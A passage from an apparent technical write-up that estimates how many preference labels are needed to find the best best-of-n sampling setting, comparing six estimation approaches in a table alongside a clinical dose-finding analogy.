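Clinical trials can work with 30 patients because the differences between doses are large. In the first row of the table above, the best dose beats its neighbors by 20 and 25 percentage points. Even with gaps that large, the designs of Zang and colleagues chose the correct dose only about a third to half of the time. In the running example, n = 25 beats n = 10 and n = 68 by only about 0.6 points. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so matching the accuracy of a 30-patient trial would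 take roughly 30,000 labels.

### The counts side by side

The last table collects the label counts for the running example. Locating the peak means a 95% chance of placing it within 20% of its true distance, and a small loss means a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of the gain. The parabola's window is centered on the peak. The counts for the two comparison-based searches are theoretical minimums for locating the peak.

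| Approach | Main assumption | Labels to locate the peak | Labels for a small loss | What goes wrong if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law fitted to six settings, up to n = 22,000 | The best-of-n formula is correct | 520 | 460 | The estimate looks precise but is wrong, or describes a peak that does not exist |
| Parabola fitted to three settings, n = 4 to 430 | The top is rounded and roughly symmetric | 4,500 | 4,200 | The estimate shifts toward the gentler side or drifts along a plateau |
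| Win rates at five settings | One peak, for location only | 150,000 | 4,500 | An adaptive search may discard the higher of two peaks |
| Direct comparisons with nested candidates | One peak and no cycles of preference | 22,000 | 1,700 to 6,600 | The search may settle on a lower peak or follow a cycle to a poor setting |
| Shared labels in ten percentile bands | All settings choose from the same model's responses | 6,300 | 5,200 | The labels say little about reinforcement learning checkpoints |
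| Model judge corrected at n = 1,024 | The judge's error grows with d² | 120, or 1,200 with checks | 100, or 1,200 with checks | The corrected curve peaks in the wrong place |
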